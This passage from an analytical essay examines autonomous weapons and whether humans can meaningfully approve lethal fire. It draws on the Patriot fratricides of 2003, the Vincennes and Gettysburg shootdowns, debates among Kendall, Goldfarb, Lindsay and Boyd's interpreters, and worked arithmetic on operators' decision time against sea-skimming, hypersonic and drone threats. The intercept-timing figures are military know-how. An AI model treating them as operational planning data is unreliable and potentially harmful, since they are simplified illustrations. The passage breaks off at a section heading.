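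Permission for one kind of automatic fire doesn't simply extend to another. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) shows why by comparing weapons that hunt radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be launched at a known or likely radar, so the pilot can consider whether that radar stands in a city. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operator decides only that radars somewhere in the area are worth hitting. An autonomous drone with several missiles could search for longer still, and if it mistook civilian objects for radars, it could keep hitting them until it ran out of ammunition. All of these weapons could use the same seeker and algorithm, but the danger grows with how long the weapon can search, how wide an area it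 covers and how much ammunition it carries.

By this measure a Phalanx gun is among the safer autonomous weapons, because it fires at short range around one ship, while a swarm searching a province for soldiers would be among the most dangerous. Horowitz adds that the autonomous weapons already accepted were never purely defensive. Nobody supervises a radar-hunting missile after launch, and the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school or hospital. But a pilot has at least judged that there is a legitimate target to attack.

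### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated defense has also killed people on its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

A Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado late on March 22 (March 23 in Kuwait). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. It was the Tornado, descending toward its base. The plane's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The system sent a friend-or-foe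 query and got no answer, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without alerting the two men on board. The soldiers had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

Accounts conflict on whether the battery was in automatic mode. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, and Hawley's account of how the Army used Patriot suggests the same. Scharre wrote that this battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that its operator authorized the shot. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes the crew having to decide whether to engage and then launching the missile. US investigators likewise concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed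 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Some of the confusion may come from the word "autonomous". The British inquiry used it because the battery, whose communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which readers could easily have taken to mean that it fired by itself. The Army's own board reports are classified, so some doubt remains, but the best reading is that a human was in the loop and approved the computer's mistake.

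After that shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check before Patriot fired again, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned the launchers to ready. On April 2, near Karbala, two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command center. Hawley writes that the officer in charge there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

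The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the command center ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quoted US Central Command's summary, which said that the center ordered the battery "to launch status" and that someone violated the proper procedures. The summary's wording fits Hawley's version, in which a person's order set off the launch but nobody knowingly approved a shot.

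It is also unclear what the batteries detected. Central Command found that they had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley and Scharre attribute the track to electromagnetic interference and say there was no missile. On Hawley's account, the interceptor's seeker searched for the supposed missile and detected the jet instead.

In the Tornado case a person approved the engagement, and in the F/A-18 case a person was supposed to be supervising. Neither arrangement prevented the mistake, partly because of how the Army had prepared its crews. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of the system's human side, Hawley (2007) found that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. He called the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The crews' training consisted largely of rote drills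 and did not cover Patriot's known trouble classifying tracks.

### What the shootdowns cost and what Patriot achieved

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion, two against friendly aircraft and nine against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements certain successes and the ninth a probable one. None of the ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces, and the board called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success".

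Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for these conditions, and recommended giving operators more control.

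Tighter control also created a risk. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

Hawley warned the Army about these problems in 1992. He thinks people are bad at supervising a system that is nearly always right, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He still supports automatic operation against a saturation attack, when a person trying to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. His position supports the case for automated defense, but it also means a stop button is weak protection unless the crew has the training and information to know when to press it.

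### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During a fight with Iranian gunboats, the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain authorized the shot. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending toward the ship.

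Advocates of autonomy can fairly cite the case as evidence that people under pressure misread good information, but it doesn't show that automatic mode would have prevented the shootdown. Aegis had the correct altitude, but in automatic mode it would have applied whatever rules the crew had written. If a rule covered any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship, the airliner could still have been shot down.

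A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says the Navy released its investigation on December 4, 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, and found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain awareness. So human approval can fail even when the ship and the aircraft belong to the same strike group.

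### Kendall's objection to the line between defense and attack

Frank Kendall rejects the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons that this reply depends on. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, he writes that nobody can sort good defensive weapons from bad offensive ones when an automated air defense can shoot down an airliner. He adds that most weapons serve both purposes and that "killing is killing". He also sees no sharp boundary between degrees of autonomy, because militaries automate target detection and planning gradually.

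He is right that a defensive label doesn't make a weapon safe. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defense, examines the loss of three airliners: the Iranian one, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. But people launched the missiles in all three cases. The losses show that air defense endangers civilians with or without automatic fire. That is a reason for stricter rules on when any such system may shoot, but it doesn't support automating attacks.

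His objection is strongest against a rule that sorts weapons by type, because a Patriot battery can defend a base or threaten every aircraft within its range. The US exemption avoids much of this problem because its conditions concern how a force uses the weapon, so the same battery can meet them in one role and fail them in another. Some cases will be hard to classify, but a commander can tell the difference between a gun defending a ship and drones sent to search a city for enemy soldiers.

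The Tornado shootdown shows a weakness that such conditions don't remove. Murray limited his question to unmanned targets, but the battery in Kuwait thought its target was unmanned. A rule about what a machine may shoot protects people only as well as the machine or its operator can identify targets. Automatic fire is therefore easier to justify over open sea with no traffic than beside an air base or under an airline route.

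### The single switch

Kendall also argues that a ban on weapons that fire without human approval would be hard to enforce. He notes that hardly anyone objects to automating everything up to the decision to engage, and in a modern weapon that decision is carried out by a switch, probably a digital one. A state could comply in public while building in the ability to close the switch automatically. Inspectors could detect this only with very detailed design information and very intrusive access, which he expects no state to grant.

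This is a serious difficulty for a treaty. The two kinds of control may differ little in hardware, since Patriot runs in both modes on the same equipment and the Army moved from one to the other in 1991. But using automatic fire well also takes preparation. The Army changed modes without preparing its crews for what Hawley regards as a qualitatively different kind of operation, and he traces the 2003 shootdowns to that choice. A state that kept automatic fire secret would have to test it and train with it in secret too, or discover its faults in battle. Tests leave more evidence than a line of code does, though Kendall may still be right that outsiders would miss it.

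The evasion argument also has little bearing on what the United States should do with its own weapons. The Pentagon can inspect its own designs, so it can enforce a rule on itself that it cannot verify in China. If automating the last step is as easy as Kendall believes, the United States could develop and test the automation while keeping a person in the decision, then use it if a war made it necessary. His argument would then weaken the case for removing people in advance.

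Kendall would hold people responsible for what their weapons do rather than impose a ban, which would require defining a forbidden weapon. Designers, testers, buyers, operators and political leaders would all have a duty to ensure that a system obeys the law of armed conflict, and in some cases they would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The 2003 cases suggest that this would be a large change. Investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, and Central Command decided that the F/A-18 case warranted no disciplinary action. Hawley traced both losses to choices that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Under Kendall's proposal, those people could also be held responsible, but only if someone could prove which of their choices led to the shot.

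## The case that human judgment is worth the delay

Attackers usually choose when to strike, so a staff planning a raid on a headquarters has more time than a crew facing an incoming missile. Some scholars and military lawyers argue that in planned attacks like the raid, a person improves the decision enough to justify the delay. Software can also shorten the delay without removing the person, as it did at Project Convergence. The dispute is then about what a person contributes in the remaining time.

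### Prediction and judgment

The fullest account of that contribution comes from Avi Goldfarb, a professor of marketing, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning has made statistical prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment it depends on, both of which may be lacking in war. They had already set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution.

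They break a decision into four parts, which match the four steps of Boyd's loop. Data describe the situation (observe). Prediction fills in what the data leave out, such as whether a shape under a tree is a tank (orient). Judgment determines how much each possible result is worth (decide). Action carries out the choice (act).

Suppose a program gives a 90 percent chance that a truck is carrying ammunition and a 10 percent chance that it is carrying a family. On a simple average, firing is worthwhile only if

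0.9 × (value of destroying the ammunition) > 0.1 × (harm of killing the family).

The commander should therefore fire only if the family's deaths would be less than nine times as bad as destroying the ammunition would be useful. If better software raises the 90 percent to 99, the limit rises to 99 times. The law of war requires more than this calculation, but however accurate the software's estimate becomes, someone still has to decide how bad the deaths would be.

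Goldfarb and Lindsay compare prediction and judgment to bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Likewise, when a force can make thousands of predictions a day, someone must judge thousands of times what the results are worth. They find a similar pattern in earlier wars. Machines took over much of the moving and shooting, and later much of the watching and reporting, but each change created new work for people elsewhere. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces hit more targets but made command more complex.

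They accept that machines can replace people where someone can state the judgment in advance. They give an example from medicine. If a diagnosis has one clear treatment, a developer can write the treatment into the software. For diabetes or depression the right treatment varies from patient to patient, so a doctor has to look at the prediction and decide. Military tasks differ in the same way, and also in how much data they offer:

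| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **People can define the judgment in advance** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **The judgment is difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A Phalanx gun over open sea belongs near the top left, since its crew can specify its targets beforehand and few other objects fly at a ship the way those targets do. The Tornado shootdown belongs at the top right because the instruction to destroy anti-radiation missiles was clear, but the data were too poor to distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft. Most attacks on land fall in the bottom row.

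Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem by using tactics missing from the training data, corrupting the data, or presenting targets that are politically damaging to hit. For this reason, they think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, though many commentators expect it to make them faster. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also warns that enemies will use poisoned data and electronic warfare to turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

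Their argument conflicts with James Lacey's plan to write the commander's intent before the war and let software agents carry it out. Lacey is trying to state every judgment in advance, which they think is often impossible in complex situations. He could reply that he assumes a general intelligence able to judge new situations for itself, whereas they were writing about machine learning as a tool for prediction. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, still finds that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment", partly because adequate data are often unavailable. Even a machine that judged well would need someone to tell it the war's aims.

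The argument leaves open when the judgment has to happen, so a commander who sets careful criteria an hour before launch may satisfy it as well as an operator who approves each shot. It is also a theory about which tasks need people, and doesn't measure how much a slower decision hurts a force in battle.

### Boyd's loop and the wrong picture

Advocates of autonomy cite Boyd to argue that the faster side wins. Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, thought they misread him. In *Speed versus Quickness*, Spinney imagines two opponents, A and B. B has the faster decision loop, but A has spent months persuading B that an attack will come at the wrong place. When A strikes, B's speed makes the mistake worse, because B rushes in the wrong direction faster than A could have moved.

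Spinney's historical example is the 1944 Normandy invasion. The Allies invented an army under General Patton to convince the Germans that the landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais. They were reading German codes, so they could check whether the deception was working and adjust it. Hitler and his high command then held back their armored reserves long enough for the Allies to secure the beachhead, although German units in the field reacted faster than Allied ones. Spinney adds that this speed later helped many German troops escape encirclement.

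Boyd's own writing supports this reading. *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 1987) opens with a list of American command failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the failed hostage rescue in Iran. Boyd wrote that the institutional response had been more and better sensors, computers and displays. He emphasized orientation instead, writing that year that it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act" (quoted in Johnson, 2022, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*). A commander who has misunderstood the situation will therefore also look for the wrong things. Chet Richards, who drew up Boyd's final diagram for him, counted 319 slides that Boyd made before his last briefing. "OODA loop" appears by itself on five of them, and none defines it.

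There is some basis for interpreting Boyd's ideas as being about speed. General Charles Krulak, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, credited him with teaching the Marines about "compressing time", according to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*. But in *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine major named Tremblay complained that his institution had come to value absolute speed over relative speed and effectiveness.

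Others doubt that the OODA model can settle the question. Daniels (2021) points out in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that Boyd devised the model for one pilot fighting another. A campaign involves many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another, and a side that rushes through its own loop may miss the best moment to act. Johnson reports that critics also call the model too abstract and impossible to falsify, while its defenders say Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested theory.

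If the defenders are right, the OODA loop is not evidence that forces with humans in the loop will lose. But the criticism doesn't show that people orient themselves better than machines do. People also misjudge situations, as the German commanders did in 1944 and the crew of the Vincennes did when they misread a correct display. Johnson makes the stronger claim that AI cannot effectively or reliably even help people understand the strategic environment. Goldfarb and Lindsay's position is easier to defend because they accept that machines can do well where data are good and goals are clear.

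### Deterrence and the opponent's point of view

Ved Shinde argues that deterrence depends on a human ability to imagine what the other side sees and what will happen next, even though machines can outfly and outshoot people. He makes this argument in *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, which the Lowy Institute published on September 29, 2026.

Shinde discusses Michael Horowitz's thought experiment about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the US ships blockading Cuba carried weapons programmed to fire at any Soviet vessel that broke the blockade. If Soviet leaders had believed this, the choice of war would have been theirs alone, which might have deterred them more strongly. But the US would have struggled to prove that the weapons were automatic, and Soviet leaders might have thought it was bluffing. The weapons could also have malfunctioned and fired the first shot.

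In theory, automation might strengthen deterrence, because nobody can talk a machine out of a threat. Shinde worries that nobody aboard the ship could back down either. This is a good reason to keep people in control during a standoff, when both sides still hope to avoid a war and an accident could start one. It matters less once they are fighting, though even then a small action can have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite General Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose choices have consequences far beyond the local fight. They expect AI to extend the reach of such soldiers, which would make their judgment matter more.

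### Who weighs civilian harm

The rule of proportionality in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying the rule means comparing things that have no common unit, such as the lives of people in an apartment block and the value of a command post in its basement.

DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who held that the law calls for a final judgment by the person who delivers the weapon. The practical reason is that circumstances change, and a street that was empty when the staff approved a strike may have a bus in it when the weapon arrives.

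Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay for West Point's Lieber Institute, that the law of war binds the people who plan and direct operations, and that an autonomous system is a weapon like any other. The commander using it must still distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh proportionality and take precautions, but can do much of this by assessing a place and a period of time. On this reading, a person doesn't have to approve each shot. But an assessment goes out of date, so the longer a weapon searches after launch, the less reliable the commander's judgment is about the target it finally hits.

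Autonomous weapons also make it harder to determine who is responsible for an unlawful attack. If a pilot knowingly bombs a school, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and what the commander ordered. But when a machine picked the target, its programmer had never heard of the school, its operator had only switched it on, and the commander may have had good reason to expect a different result.

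In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, Kendall proposes shared liability instead of a ban. He suggests naming one official and one organization to test each weapon and certify that it complies with the law, much as aviation authorities certify that aircraft are safe to fly. He would also consider holding machines to a stricter limit on civilian harm than people now face, but would not accept a looser one.

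Kendall admits that legal theorists still have to work out whom to hold accountable and by what standard. His answer is clearest for leaders who direct or permit the slaughter of innocents, since they are already responsible for it. It is least clear when a certified weapon kills civilians by mistake even though everyone did their job properly. Strict liability could cover that case, but he proposes it only for "some cases" and doesn't identify them. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that "everyone is responsible, and no one is" when judgment is spread across an organization.

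Liability also comes after the attack. The prospect of punishment may make designers and commanders more careful, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to notice the bus. Kendall's certifying official could establish that a weapon can usually distinguish a bus from a troop carrier, but someone else would have to decide whether a particular target was worth the risk to the people near it.

### Approval without judgment

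All of these arguments assume that the person in the loop exercises judgment. Some of the strongest supporters of human responsibility doubt that approving a machine's choices counts as exercising judgment. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Kahn (2025) says the phrase "human-in-the-loop" creates a "false sense of security". Because of automation bias, putting a person in front of the screen doesn't by itself prevent mistakes.

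Her example of human control making things worse is the launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick while the catapult fires, because the computer sets the right angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, the pilot should stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely, and the pilot remains responsible. The example shows that a person can be responsible for an action without directly controlling it. But a catapult launch has one goal and well-understood physics, so it is weak evidence about choosing targets in a town.

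*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay for the National Defense University in April, describes how human approval becomes a formality. The software filters and ranks the options before the operator sees them, and fast operations leave little time to look for others. As the system keeps performing well, people question it less. The system that helped choose the target may also report the result, so commanders can conclude that a strike worked because the model's outputs agree with one another.

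Carey writes that an operator who approves targets in seconds "is not exercising judgment" and often only adds a human signature to the machine's decision. ARI similarly expects supervision by people on the loop to become rubber-stamping when decision times shrink.

When reviewers approve targets without properly checking them, advocates of autonomy see a reason to remove the reviewers. Writers who defend human judgment want to change the reviewers' job instead, so that they check properly or make their judgments at a point when they are able to. A force could also test whether its reviewers are checking by adding known errors to the target list and counting how many they reject.

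### A power to refuse, or command in advance

In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what the system proposes. To do all of these, an operator needs to see why the machine chose a target and have enough time to disagree. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, also from the National Defense University, similarly calls for commanders at every level to keep the ability to intervene, redirect or stop an action. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human approval once an operation reaches a set threshold of escalation, along with outputs that people can understand and records that investigators can check afterward.

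This arrangement gives the most up-to-date judgment but takes the most time. Annett and Giordano don't say where the thresholds should be, and they allow more autonomy in time-sensitive operations, the ones in dispute. Their definition also lets people exercise the power "through upstream design authority", so an engineer's choice years earlier could count as involvement. They read Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI-based systems, which is true only if involvement includes designing a weapon or authorizing its use.

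Carey thinks the power to refuse each shot cannot be the main safeguard, because it requires a working radio link, enough time and an operator who isn't busy. In Ukraine, he writes, jamming often cuts the link in a zone that one commander estimates extends about 25 kilometers on each side of the front. Fiber-optic cables keep some drones connected, and he accepts that people can still approve attacks where conditions allow. Where they don't, he wants commanders to make their decisions before launch.

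One of these decisions is how to program the system: which kinds of target it may attack, under which rules and with how much autonomy. Aegis crews already work this way, but Carey explains why it is harder with drones. A warship moves slowly, while one drone may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single flight. A program strict enough to protect the village would waste most of the drone's autonomy over the empty ground, and jamming could prevent anyone from changing the program during the flight.

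He would therefore tie the program to a map on which commanders divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each and set a time limit. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a drone certified for the task could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a system with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behavior at a boundary without a radio link. If the time ran out, it would fall back to its most restrictive mode. Armies already use "kill boxes" and no-fire areas, which work similarly.

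This gives investigators a person to question, because every cell has an author and an expiry time. It also gives someone time to think about the decision. But the map can become outdated. If a family returns to a farmhouse an hour after a commander has marked its cell empty, the drone will treat the area as free of civilians until the designation expires. Shorter expiry times would reduce that danger but give the staff more work. Carey says that keeping the designations right as the battle moves "is the real work", and he would welcome maps drafted by AI once it can classify cells better than people. Commanders could then approve those maps as carelessly as operators now approve targets, though they would have more time to read them.

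DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt a standard of meaningful human control, exercised by people at different stages of a system's development and use. This suits a force that has a working communications link in only some places. A planner could use Carey's map in areas where the link is jammed and still require a person to approve targets near a town, where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

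Either arrangement depends on training. Kahn thinks armed forces may train people better than companies do, because they control how their people test, learn and use a system. Annett and Giordano want operators to learn how AI shapes what they notice, as well as how to run it. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask for still more. They want junior soldiers who can judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, understand the local politics and reprogram a system when something unforeseen happens. Few soldiers can do all of that today, and training does not help an operator who has only two seconds and a single image to judge by.

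## How much time a human has against missiles and swarms

Whether an operator has two seconds or two minutes depends on how far away the defender first sees the threat, how fast it approaches and how long the defender's own equipment takes. Simple arithmetic can therefore test the time premise:

decision time = (detection distance − distance of the last useful intercept) ÷ threat speed − system time

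The last useful intercept is the closest point at which destroying the threat still protects the target. It must be some distance from the target, because a missile's wreckage keeps flying and can spray a ship with debris and burning fuel. The first specification for the Phalanx gun set this distance at 230 yards, according to the blog Naval Gazing. System time is the number of seconds it takes for the radar and computer to establish a track, the launcher to fire and the interceptor to reach the intercept point.

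If the answer is negative, the defense fails even without a human in the loop. The defender then needs a longer detection range or a faster interceptor.

The three cases below are illustrations. They use round numbers, assume constant speeds and suppose that each interceptor hits.

### A missile just above the waves

Sea-skimming missiles fly a few meters above the water so that the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar. Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles* (2014) puts the radar horizon at about 30 km, and Fandom's *Sea skimming* gives 28 to 46 km. Navy Matters (2018) lists anti-ship missiles with speeds from Mach 0.8 to Mach 3, or roughly 270 to 1,000 meters per second. From 30 km, a missile arrives in 100 seconds at 300 m/s and 30 seconds at 1,000 m/s.

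System time comes off those totals. A textbook example by Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, allows ten seconds between detection and launch. For the Sea Sparrow, a standard NATO ship-defense missile, the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives a best intercept range of 1.5 to 6.5 km, after 6 to 25 seconds of flight. If the crew accepts an intercept at 1.5 km, it has:

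- against the slower missile, (30 − 1.5) ÷ 0.3 − 10 − 6 = 79 seconds
- against the faster missile, (30 − 1.5) ÷ 1 − 10 − 6 = 12.5 seconds

A captain who prefers to hit the missile at 6.5 km, to leave room for a second shot, has 43 seconds in the slower case. In the faster case, the time available is minus 11.5 seconds, so this interceptor cannot reach that point in time even if the computer fires it.

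A person therefore has time to make a decision about a single subsonic missile, but only a little for a supersonic one. Several missiles at once are much harder to handle. Ousborne noted in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 paper from Johns Hopkins, that French and Swedish manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could arrive almost simultaneously. If four supersonic missiles appear together, a person has about three seconds for each instead of 12.5.

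Better sensors can give the crew some of this time back. Boord and Hoffman note that a radar four times as high detects low-flying missiles at roughly twice the distance. A ship can't carry a mast that tall, but an aircraft can carry a radar and pass the track to the ship. Detecting the supersonic missile at 60 km would raise the crew's time from 12.5 seconds to 42.5.

A crew also has less time as a missile gets past each layer of defense. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automated close-in gun shot it down, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 m/s, a missile covers eight miles in 43 seconds and one mile in about five. A crew can approve shots in the outer layer and still rely on an automatic gun for any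 missile that gets through.

### A hundred drones

If the hundred drones that General Murray asked his audience to imagine fly at 40 m/s (about 90 miles an hour) and the defenders' radar detects them at 4 km, they arrive in 100 seconds. Even ignoring the time the defensive system itself needs, one person who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve only twenty before the drones arrive. Approving a hundred would take 500 seconds.

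But the weapons also take time to fire. In one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, the defender fires a second missile five seconds after the first. At that rate, a launcher needs more than eight minutes to fire a hundred interceptors, even if nobody has to approve the shots. If the operator approves each target while the launcher fires at the previous one, approval adds only five seconds in total. A base would need five such launchers to fire a hundred shots in the time available, and five operators could roughly keep up with them. Approval limits the rate of fire when the weapons can switch targets faster than the operators can, as a group of fast guns or lasers might.

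Detection distance matters at least as much. One person could approve all hundred shots if the radar detected the drones at 20 km, since they would take 500 seconds to arrive. If jamming hid them until they were 1 km away, the person would have 25 seconds, enough to approve five shots. Murray's drones stayed hidden until the last moment, and under that condition it is true that a human has too little time to approve each shot individually.

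### A hypersonic missile

The slowest hypersonic missiles fly at about 1.5 km per second. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes two types. A glide vehicle is launched by a rocket and then glides without power along the outer atmosphere, while a cruise missile has an engine that takes in air. Both can maneuver, and they fly lower than intercontinental ballistic missiles, so they may evade defenses built for other weapons.

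At 1.5 km/s a missile covers 135 km in 90 seconds, which is a small part of a long flight. Klare describes China's DF-17 as a medium-range missile that carries a glide vehicle, and "medium-range" usually means 1,000 to 3,000 km. Covering those distances takes 11 to 33 minutes at a constant 1.5 km/s, or five and a half to 17 minutes at twice that speed. Satellites can detect the heat of the rocket at launch. If detecting the launch and passing on the warning took one minute, the defenders would know of an attack at least four and a half minutes before impact in these cases, and usually much earlier.

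Launch warning doesn't tell a crew where to aim, because the missile can turn on the way. The crew still has to wait for a good track. To estimate what is left after that, suppose the radar acquires the missile at 135 km and the last useful intercept is at 30 km. A hypothetical air-defense system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) reacts in eight seconds and fires a missile that averages Mach 5, which would take 20 seconds to fly 30 km. The crew then has:

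(135 − 30) ÷ 1.5 − 8 − 20 = 42 seconds

That is more than three times as long as the crew had against the supersonic sea-skimmer. The hypersonic missile is faster, but it flies high, so the radar can detect it from much farther away. If the radar doesn't acquire it until it is 75 km away, however, the crew has two seconds.

Emil Michael's orbital interceptor would have to reach the missile during its 90-second climb. If satellites took 30 seconds to confirm the launch and the interceptor took 50 seconds to arrive, a person would have ten seconds to decide. The 30 and 50 seconds are guesses, but any plausible figures would leave very little time. Of the hypersonic cases, this one best supports the premise.

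### Decisions in the Red Sea

US Navy crews have already had to decide within seconds whether to shoot at incoming missiles. The Houthis in Yemen fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea from late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of US Central Command, put their speed at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. TWZ's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles* quotes an interview in which he said a destroyer captain had "about nine to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney gave a similar range, nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish", in Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*.

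Cooper also said that about 75 seconds passed between launch and impact, according to The Palestine Chronicle. At the speed he gave, a missile travels only about 100 km in that time. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of the broadcast, gives the range of some of these missiles as about 300 miles, and a shot from that far would take around six minutes, so his 75 seconds must describe a fairly close launch. On Cooper's figures, detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight took at least a minute of that time, which left the captain about 15 seconds at most.

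Four American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles by the time CBS News visited them. According to Cooper, a person decided to fire, though he didn't explain how much the ship's computers had done first. So a missile flying at Mach 5 doesn't rule out a human decision. But these crews were expecting attacks from a known direction, the missiles came in small numbers, and ballistic missiles tend to follow a more predictable path than gliders. Nine seconds may be enough to approve a well-rehearsed shot, but it is very little time to notice that the track on the screen is an airliner.

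The premise that a human has too little time to respond holds for large raids that appear late, groups of supersonic sea-skimmers, and intercepts in the first seconds after launch. It fails for single subsonic missiles, drones that radar detects from far away, and some hypersonic missiles.

### Approving a group, an area or a period

Even where the premise holds, it rules out only one kind of approval, in which a person considers each target separately. The same hundred drones give very different results if the person approves something larger:

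| What the person approves | Human time during the attack | Average attention per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone, at 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Five groups of twenty, at 5 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Five groups of twenty, at 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 1 second |
| Everything hostile in one sector for ten minutes, at 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Criteria set before the attack | None | None |

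A weapon that fires only at a group of targets a person has approved can count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Group approval works well when everything in the group is alike. But a group of twenty could include a returning friendly drone, and a person who looks at the group for five seconds probably won't notice it.

Approving a sector or a time period goes further, because it also covers objects that appear after the decision. The person has judged the place and what else is likely to be in it, and the machine selects the targets. Someone can still watch and stop the machine, but with a hundred drones on the screen, that person would catch only an obvious mistake.

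Pre-authorization removes the human decision time from the formula because the decision is made before the attack. Ousborne recommended this in 1993, when he wanted operators to adapt their weapons to the threat "with preestablished doctrine rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time". He was writing about coastal waters full of airliners and merchant ships, where identifying targets is hardest, so the rules would need to be good.

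Early warning of a hypersonic launch gives a commander time to authorize fire in advance. Ten minutes before impact is too early to aim an interceptor, but it leaves enough time to check which friendly aircraft are in a sector, order them out, and free the defenses to fire there for a quarter of an hour. The commander can take minutes to decide, and the defenses can still fire as quickly as a fully automatic system. The commander gives up approving each shot but still decides whether to allow fire, which is a much smaller concession than advocates of the general claim demand.

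### How many drones one person can direct

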